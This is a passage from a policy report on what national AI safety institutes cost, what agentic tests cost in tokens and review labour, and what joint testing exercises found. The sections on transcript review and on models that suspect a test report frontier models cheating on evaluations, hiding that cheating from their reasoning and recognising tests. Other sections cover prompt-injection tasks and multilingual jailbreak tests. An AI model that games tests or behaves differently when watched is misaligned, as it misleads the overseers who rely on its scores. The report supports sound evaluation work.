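A more doubtful assumption is that tests will last many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who built them for other work. Once every new model passes a test, it can't be used to tell which model is more capable, and solutions can leak into training data. IFP itself describes Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a marked jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. A jump like that can make existing hacking tasks too easy.

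Suppose 70 people take a year to build a full set of tests. If the tests last five years, replacing them takes the equivalent of 14 people a year, which frees 56 for other work. If they last two years, only 35 people are free, and if they last one year, nobody is.

Using one salary for all staff matters less. IFP acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, and the two errors partly cancel out. If 36 support staff cost $200,000 each and 20 senior researchers cost $500,000 each, the equipped centre would be only about $3 million cheaper.

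The average may be too high, though. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost the government, assumed that each NIST employee would cost $250,000 in 2025 under a bill on AI security incidents (CBO 2024) and $270,000 under one on voluntary AI guidelines (CBO 2024). At those rates, a 57-person centre would cost $18.5–20 million, which the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would cover. IFP may also count some overhead twice, since its multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's internal running costs. Without the additional 10%, the equipped centre would cost about $76 million.

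A cheaper post is no use if nobody suitable will take it. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that the government struggles to compete with industry because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. Higher salaries would address only the first of these. IFP notes that the centre would need special pay authorities for its most senior researchers, because the ordinary pay scale stops at the salary used in IFP's model.

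### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), another Washington think tank, published a budget of $59.2 million for the US centre. It covers 100 staff at $342,000 each, $5 million for computing and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. The staff include ten hacking specialists, ten biologists and 20 general AI scientists. The cost per employee is almost the same as in IFP's budget, but the $20 million is a third of the total, while IFP allots about a twelfth to contracts and grants, so the CNAS centre would probably buy more of its tests than IFP's would.

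The most expensive proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates $67–155 million a year for a body with 80–150 technical staff, plus $155–275 million to set it up. Secure computing probably explains much of the difference from other proposals. The memo proposes letting staff load companies' own models in a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can resist foreign governments' hackers.

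FAS cites an estimate that a secure testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the $5.7 million in IFP's equipped version would rent about 217 chips for a year, and the $1.8 million in the limited version would rent about 67. But ordinary rented chips would not be secure enough for such a cluster. An institute that tests closed models only on the developers' servers could avoid most of this expense.

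The lowest published figure comes from the Australian charity Good Ancestors, whose *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed A$8–50 million a year for an Australian body, or about US$5–33 million at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. The charity argued that this was a tiny fraction of the economic gains from faster AI adoption. That argument is about value for money, so it is weak evidence that A$8 million would pay for adequate testing.

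### What US$5–10 million could buy

Staff costs depend heavily on local salaries. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for senior technical jobs as $52,000–109,000 at the EU AI Office, which supervises AI models for the European Commission, and $126,000–175,000 at the UK institute. Multiplying the midpoints by 1.8 gives total costs per employee of about $145,000 and $270,000. The multiplier comes from NIST, so it may not hold in other countries.

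A small evaluator covering one field might start with CNAS's figure of ten specialists per field and add six AI scientists and engineers, two information security staff and four people for management, administration and outside relations. With IFP's allowances for overhead, contracts and computing, this team of 22 would cost $10 million at Washington pay, $7.7 million at UK pay and $4.1 million at EU pay.

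| Pay level | With $5m a year | With $10m a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 26 staff: one field and a little other work | 53 staff: two fields, plus standards and advice |
| UK institute | 14 staff: existing tests and joint exercises | 28 staff: one field, plus a small advice team |
| Washington | 11 staff: existing tests | 22 staff: one field and nothing else |

Lower salaries do not make computing cheaper, so the 8% share that gives the American centre about $31,000 of computing per employee gives only $13,000 at EU pay. Restoring the full $31,000 is probably worth it, though it would cut the $5 million EU-level team from 26 people to 24. None of these budgets could support a highly secure facility, since FAS's lowest set-up cost is more than 15 times the larger budget.

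*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in Australia, a founding member of the Network, records a budget of A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that, or about US$5 million a year. Of the institute's four teams, one tests models and the others track risks, advise agencies and work with regulators. If the money paid for 14 people, including two support staff, and the rest were split equally among the teams, only three would test models.

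The department planned to have in-house testing of leading models running by 30 April 2026. The Australian institute had a first-year budget of A$3.5 million and was still recruiting when senators questioned its funding in mid-2026. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that Senator David Pocock contrasted the institute with its better-funded British and Canadian counterparts. Industry minister Tim Ayres replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would grow stronger over time.

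Canada's total is in the same range, at about US$7 million a year, of which C$4.6 million stays inside government. Under the model, at C$200,000 per employee, that would pay for 17 people and about C$310,000 of computing, so Canada could struggle to cover even one field without borrowing staff. Singapore's institute may have a similar income. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, puts it at around A$11 million (US$7 million) a year, though this is not officially confirmed and the sum may cover work other than AI testing.

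### Can a small team be enough?

With Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, a team of 14 could spend its time running and adapting tests instead of writing its own framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that Inspect lets countries share the capacity to evaluate models even though they don't share authority. The team would still need engineers who could tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or a faulty set-up.

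Specialisation also helps a small evaluator. In a survey of 139 AI safety and policy professionals, one respondent suggested that Australia's expertise in quarantine and agricultural pathogens would suit it to testing AI systems that could design biological threats. Australia's AI Safety Institute already works with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and electronic intelligence. If those organisations provide the specialists, a small team can concentrate on the AI side of a test.

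Several governments could share one evaluator. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single African institute that would test locally developed models and research regional risks. Ten governments contributing $1 million each could fund a 22-person team, even at Washington pay rates. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) also see regional bodies as a way to avoid duplication. But they warn that governments may withhold security information from one another, and that companies may be less willing to allow tests if the results will be widely shared. A shared body would therefore be better suited to testing models in local languages than to tests that need secret information about attackers.

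An evaluator can probably be too small. It needs someone to maintain sandboxes, someone to negotiate with developers and someone who understands the risk, whether it tests two models a year or twenty. If a team has only two hacking specialists, it loses half its hacking expertise when one resigns. Joint work also takes a larger share of a small team's resources. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that cooperation requires staff time, capacity and possibly money. Lending two people to a joint exercise for three months would use 3.6% of a 14-person body's annual working time, but only 0.5% of that of a 100-person technical team.

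A low budget can also put off recruits. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half of the 139 professionals would not take a job at an Australian body with a budget under A$10 million a year. The government provides less than that. According to Failure First, a site on AI safety research, 77% recommended at least A$25 million a year. Good Ancestors, which had campaigned for the body, ran the survey, and people may accept jobs that they reject in a questionnaire. Money alone would not solve the problem, since 90% also said that an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker.

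It is harder to establish whether developers also take a small body less seriously. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* attributes the UK institute's early access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to funding 16 times Australia's. Money probably helped, but so did an early start and close links with British security agencies. The US centre has obtained testing agreements on a small budget, which is evidence against a strict minimum level of funding for securing developers' cooperation.

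Control over resources may matter as much as their size. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, money and model access those tests required never achieved more than partial independence. Twelve projects are a small sample, and two of them did not run models, but the finding gives a small evaluator reason to prefer a modest computing budget of its own to a larger gift of credits that a company could withdraw. The evaluator would also need funding that lasts from one generation of models to the next, so that it could repeat a test when a developer claims to have fixed a problem.

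## Experiments on what agentic tests cost in computing and labour

A small institute can afford the computing for most of today's agentic tests, but not for many tests of the newest models on tasks that would take a person a week. On shorter tasks, paying people to check the results can easily cost more than the computing. Saving on either can distort the results, because a model given too few tokens looks weaker than it is, and a model whose cheating goes unnoticed can look stronger.

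### The UK briefing of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, a research briefing on how an agent's score changes with its token budget. Its main measure for hacking was the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million.

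The institute found that longer tasks need more tokens, both in 78 of its own hacking tasks and in 211 software tasks from METR, the non-profit tester. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

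*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 12 | 1m | 10m | 11.7 points |
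| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 100 | 64,000 | 5m | 11.9 points |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 86 | Up to 7.3m | 10m | 1.3 points |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 100 | Up to 16m | 30m | 0.3 points |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 100 | 16,000 | 10m | 0.3 points |
| Short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50m | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100m | Three of five models still improving |

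The two software rows are consistent with the briefing, which reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published software tests often allow more than a million tokens already, so most of that gain comes before the top of the usual range. On the medical conversations, by contrast, every model stopped improving within a very small budget. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from 12 tasks and the gains varied widely between models.

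The experimenters also made some tasks easier than they would be in real life. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in half of the attempts at tasks other than hacking, it learned whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for questions of expert knowledge. However, McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

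The briefing does not include the cost of the tests. The five sets of tasks outside hacking took 23,880 attempts (398 tasks × 6 models × 10 attempts), which would have cost about $24,000 at an average of $1 per attempt, or about $240,000 at $10. AISI did publish costs for an earlier hacking experiment in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

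### Other measurements of success against budget

In the March experiment, which the UK institute ran with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 2 million to 4 million, but takes 12.5 times as many additional tokens. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

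Models also perform better on longer attacks when given more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks and reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An operator can get this improvement without special skill by paying for more tokens.

Extra spending may help agents less on defensive tasks than on hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but that spending more did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive benchmark. On the defensive benchmark, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the important clue.

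METR (2026) draws from such differences the practical rule that a plain score is enough if more spending hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to take spending into account. Few publishers provide the information needed to apply this rule. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the non-hacking benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no spending limit. An institute that relies on other people's results will often be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small test budget.

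### What a test costs at current prices

The computing cost of a test is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a cost of about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token (Bowley, 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*), so an attempt using the same number of tokens would cost about $425.

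The writer Breunig gave a much higher figure, estimating that one such attempt with Mythos Preview cost $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this estimate prices every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, although text it reads costs only $25 per million. Judging by the Opus bill, even $25 is too high for an average. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, and providers presumably give a large discount on text they have already processed.

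The table prices agentic tests at 85 cents per million tokens for Opus 4.6 and $4.25 for Mythos Preview. A question-and-answer test has no long history to bill at a discount, so the table prices all its tokens at the full output rate, which is $25 per million for Opus 4.6 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Tasks × attempts × tokens | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 1,000 × 1 × 500 | $12.50 | $62.50 |
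| Short hacking tasks, small budget | 70 × 5 × 2.5m | $744 | $3,719 |
| Short hacking tasks, large budget | 70 × 5 × 50m | $14,875 | $74,375 |
| One simulated network attack | 1 × 10 × 100m | $850 | $4,250 |
| Week-long tasks | 20 × 5 × 1bn | $85,000 | $425,000 |

The second and fourth rows follow the UK institute's set-ups, and the last row is hypothetical. The agentic figures are upper limits, because many attempts end early. At $10 per attempt, the average in March, the short hacking tasks with a large budget would cost $3,500 instead of $14,875.

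An institute with $5 million a year would have about $340,000 for computing under the Institute for Progress's model, which sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. The question-and-answer test would use very little of that. One set of short hacking tasks with a large budget would use at most 4% of it at Opus prices and 22% at Mythos prices. The week-long tasks would use a quarter of it at Opus prices and cost more than the full amount at Mythos prices.

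Repeated attempts would soon use up the rest of the allowance. If the institute tested 12 models a year on the short hacking tasks at Mythos prices, and each attempt used the same share of its budget as the UK institute's attempts did on average, the final runs would cost $210,000. If staff needed as many attempts again to tune the scaffold and prompts, the total would be $420,000, well over the allowance, before any tests for biological or other risks.

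### How a cheap test understates a risk

The UK institute illustrates the problem with a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a government would warn network operators once a model's success rate reached 20%. Since each doubling of tokens adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and pass 20% only at about 14 million. An institute could therefore test with 10 million tokens, five times the smaller amount, and still report that the model was below the warning level.

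Running fewer attempts can also cause an institute to miss a model's ability. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. If its true success rate was 30%, an institute that could pay for only three attempts would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no success.

A small token budget is less of a problem when the purpose is to compare models. The UK institute (AISI) matched Chinese open-weight models with older closed models of similar hacking ability, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks, and got the same matches with 50 million. It has also kept the 2.5-million limit for tracking progress, while acknowledging that this understates what the latest models can do. Without the limit, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons.

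An institute with little money could use this difference to save some. It could run five of its hardest tasks, five times each, with 50 million tokens and check whether the success rate was still rising at the end. This would cost at most about $1,100 at Opus prices or $5,300 at Mythos prices. If the success rate had levelled off early, staff could run the other tasks with fewer tokens; otherwise, they could report the score as a minimum. The UK institute is developing methods to find the smallest token budget that gives informative results and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

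### Why falling prices help less with new models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $15,000 to demonstrate today would cost about $1,150 in a year and less than $90 in two years.

The falling cost of reaching a given score is a great help to an institute that wants to repeat an old test. But much of the fall comes from newer, cheaper models that match the scores of older, expensive ones, and an institute that has to find out what the newest model can do cannot substitute a cheaper one. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 at five times the price per token.

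The tasks also have to get longer as models improve. The UK institute had estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, and the tokens a task needs rise roughly in line with its length. If the newest models' price per token stayed the same, the cost of a test at the limit of their ability would rise from $15,000 to almost $90,000 in a year. The cost could rise faster, since the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper when the institute measures it with 50 million tokens.

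Cheap open-weight models can reduce part of the cost. A 100-million-token attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. Engineers could use one of these models to find faults in a new test and save a more expensive model for the final run. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in most of the institute's hacking comparisons, so their scores would not show a sudden improvement in the leading models.

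Lower prices also help attackers. An attack that needs a billion tokens may be too expensive for most criminals this year and affordable next year, so an institute may have to retest an unchanged model with a larger budget.

### Why people must read transcripts

A model may pass an agentic test by cheating. To find out how often this had happened, Hamin and Edelman searched the US centre's past tests for models that had found the answer somewhere off limits or had satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the intended work (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*).

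Successful cheating was rare in most tests. It accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and a similar share on a set of software repairs, but at least 4.8% on an internal set of hacking tasks. At a rate of 4.8%, a test with 350 attempts would include about 17 false successes. If the model also succeeded 35 times without cheating, its score would be about 15% instead of 10%.

Spot checks often miss rare cheating. A tester who reads 20 transcripts at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case if cheating occurs in 4.8% of transcripts, but only a 6% chance if it occurs in 0.3%. Reading every transcript is slow because each can run to dozens of pages and the UK institute's automated tests produce thousands, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

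Reading 350 transcripts at an hour each would take one person ten weeks. UK pay implies an all-in cost of about $270,000 a year per person, so the reading would cost about $54,000. The tokens for the same test would cost $3,500–17,500 at the average use in March.

The US centre also found reading every transcript infeasible, so it built a review tool on the UK institute's free Inspect software. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several AI models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the tool averages the scores. Staff then checked every case of successful cheating that the centre reported.

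With such a tool, staff spend less time reading transcripts and more time designing the review. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff wrote examples for each benchmark, checked early results by hand and revised the instructions where the AI reviewers disagreed. They also had to repair the tests by restricting internet access and rewriting unclear rules. If the tool flagged 50 of the 350 transcripts and staff also read 15 others at random, the reading would fall to 65 hours and cost about $10,000. Someone would still need to understand hacking well enough to recognise an unintended solution.

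The UK institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of hacking attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Many attempts to cheat fail, so these rates do not measure how inaccurate the scores were. Testers cannot simply ask a model whether it cheated, because in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. The institute manually reviews transcripts before it publishes results on ability, and says the extra checking slows it down.

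Transcripts can also show that a score is too low because the model refused a task or a faulty tool stopped it from finishing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in the UK institute's tests, and staff overcame this by repeating the tasks. A team that looked only at the final score would have mistaken those refusals for inability.

Automated review can fail because of poor records as well as poor judgement. When Anthropic looked for tests in which its models had reached real outside systems, an automated search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes widening the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which the company's Claude model reviewed 9.2 million. A small institute will have far fewer transcripts, but it still needs an engineer who knows which tests produced records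 and where those records are stored.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model recognises a behavioural test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Models in use are also getting harder to monitor. The UK institute, AISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

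Testers can try to make a scenario more realistic, which requires people who know what work in a bank or a software company looks like. They can also run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the results. This doubles the number of attempts and requires careful statistics, because changing the wording may alter the task's difficulty as well as how likely the model is to detect the test.

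A model may suspect it is being tested without writing this down, so Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. By this measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

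Outside testers usually cannot apply these tools to a closed model, and they may not even see all of its written reasoning. The UK institute, for example, lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. An institute can apply the tools to an open-weight model if it has researchers who can interpret the results.

### Building harder tests and running them safely

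Test builders also have to make new tests as models improve. At the start of December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK institute had built, so the institute will need a harder one to measure the next improvement. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and warns that such tests are "significantly more complex and expensive". Even the UK institute had help from the security company SpecterOps with its simulated networks.

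More capable agents also require more supervision. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the UK institute's incident in summer 2026, several of its teams worked on the new safeguards with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could resume around the start of October. An institute with only one engineering team would have had to assign the same repairs to the people who normally build and run its tests.

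## Joint exercises: what the institutes did when they tested together

The Network has published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The British and Singaporean institutes ran models in all three. The American, Japanese, French and South Korean institutes each ran models in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, although both did skilled work on languages and transcripts.

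Adan and colleagues, who classified every member's role in the official reports, found no later Network exercise by October 2026. The AI Security Institute's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions new guidance and papers but no new joint test. South Korea and Singapore did run two rounds of agent tests as a pair, and published the results in January and June 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Attempts per task | Scoring |
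|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public question sets, one of them in 14 languages | Not stated | Program |
| Multilingual, 2025: safeguards | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | 1 | One machine judge, and people |
| Multilingual, 2025: hacking | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks in two languages, 13,000 French-supplied prompts | 10 | Automatic, with people reading transcripts |
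| Agentic, 2025: leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | 1 | Two machine judges, and people |
| Agentic, 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 tasks | 10 | Automatic, with people reading transcripts |
| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 (final round) | Three unnamed models | 12 office and customer service tasks | 10 by each institute | One machine judge; people checked 10% |

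### The 2024 pilot

American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether a model makes things up) and MMMLU (a test of knowledge in 14 languages). They expected the model to do well on the first two. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, and the teams met every week to compare their methods.

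| Test | UK | US | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 94.8% | 96.4% | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 73.3 | 82.7 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score, 89.9%, was more than six points lower. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on its length. When they aligned these settings, the gap almost disappeared. Without the other teams' results for comparison, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first score.

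The teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning its prompts. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four. Answers were graded by F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one for the same model, so institutes that want comparable scores have to agree on the prompts first.

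Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer. The other seven members had given "input" on the pilot, but the Network did not record what each contributed.

### The multilingual exercise of 2025

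Singapore and Japan led the language tests to find out whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Forty-eight came from a dataset by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and the rest from Meta and the industry group MLCommons. Members' translations came to more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages, such as Cantonese, had only part of the set.

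Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, with at least one of the models giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

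A third model judged the same answers. It disagreed with the human judges more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Its typical mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about using a lock of hair they had from a named man for a DNA test. The tested model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge model accepted this answer, but the human judge did not.

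Human judgements had problems too. Canadian staff translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Most languages also had few annotators, so one person's mistakes could affect the result.

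The published scores come from a single run in each language. Singapore had first run the English set three times and the Japanese set twice, and found the results consistent enough to rely on one run. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Repeating a test this way requires working software and access to the models, but not the ability to design a test.

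The UK institute led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it ran Mistral Large on Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each in English and Korean, 800 attempts in all. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. South Korea and Japan supplied translations, and other members helped analyse the transcripts. All the participants used the UK institute's Inspect software and agreed on prompts at the start, which made the review faster than in the pilot. The summary gives no success rates for either benchmark, so it is better evidence of how the institutes cooperated than of what the model could do.

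### The agentic exercise: leaks and fraud

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, call the exercise of July 2025 the Network's largest so far. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud. It gave two agents simulated tools, such as programs that pretended to send money or search a website, and three kinds of task:

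- harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport
- innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger
- innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password

Singapore's main test ran two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages, for a total of 2,808 attempts. Members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Tools were harder to translate than questions because a name changed in a task also had to change in every tool that used it. Some tools failed because of translation mistakes.

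The larger, closed-weight agent passed 46% of the tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages). The smaller, open-weight agent averaged 23% (14% to 35%). A failure did not necessarily mean that the agent did harm, since refusing an innocent request counted as a failure and being unable to operate a tool could too. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

Poor ability could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian analysts found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

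The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, but one run is too few to rank the languages reliably. With one attempt at each of 156 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points if the two results are independent, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 21 points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because the languages shared the same tasks.

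Machine judges did worse here than in the multilingual exercise, although the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. One judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili generally had the highest disagreement rates. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, both classified a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as innocent. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than people. Disagreement was too frequent for participants to leave the scoring of agents to machines.

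### The agentic exercise: hacking

Britain led the hacking part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the UK institute, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the models. They used the 40 Cybench tasks again and 79 easier ones from a set called Intercode. Two models each tried every task ten times, for a total of 2,380 attempts before any changes to the settings. At one of the standard settings, the models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the Intercode tasks but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the Cybench tasks.

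The three teams then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one model. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried many more approaches to the Intercode tasks, but its average score fell by about 39%. Because a setting that suits one model may worsen another's performance, participants need to try several settings for each model before the final run.

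Neither model gained much from a budget above a million tokens. The stronger one used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model kept repeating plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the UK institute's 2026 results on token budgets showed that it did not.

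Faults in the test setup caused some of the failures. Analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for error messages and found signs of a problem with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the sandbox could not reach, and both models failed it every time.

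Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with this analysis, which covered invented facts, repeated actions, abandoned tasks and faulty tool calls. The work requires people who understand hacking and can follow an agent's reasoning, but a member can do it without running a model.

### South Korea and Singapore test the same agents twice

The two institutes wanted to know whether agents leak private information during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. Each built its own software and tested the same three models on the same scenarios. In the first round, each institute ran each model ten times on each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 660 runs, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

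The best model completed 39% of its runs correctly and safely in Singapore but 8% in South Korea. South Korea stopped 41 of the weakest model's 110 runs at the interaction limit, compared with 13 in Singapore. The institutes attributed the differences in scores to their different set-ups and scaffolds.

They refined the test and ran it again with 12 scenarios, six from each institute, for a total of 720 runs. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report how often each model met every requirement for both correctness and safety:

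| Scenarios and model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
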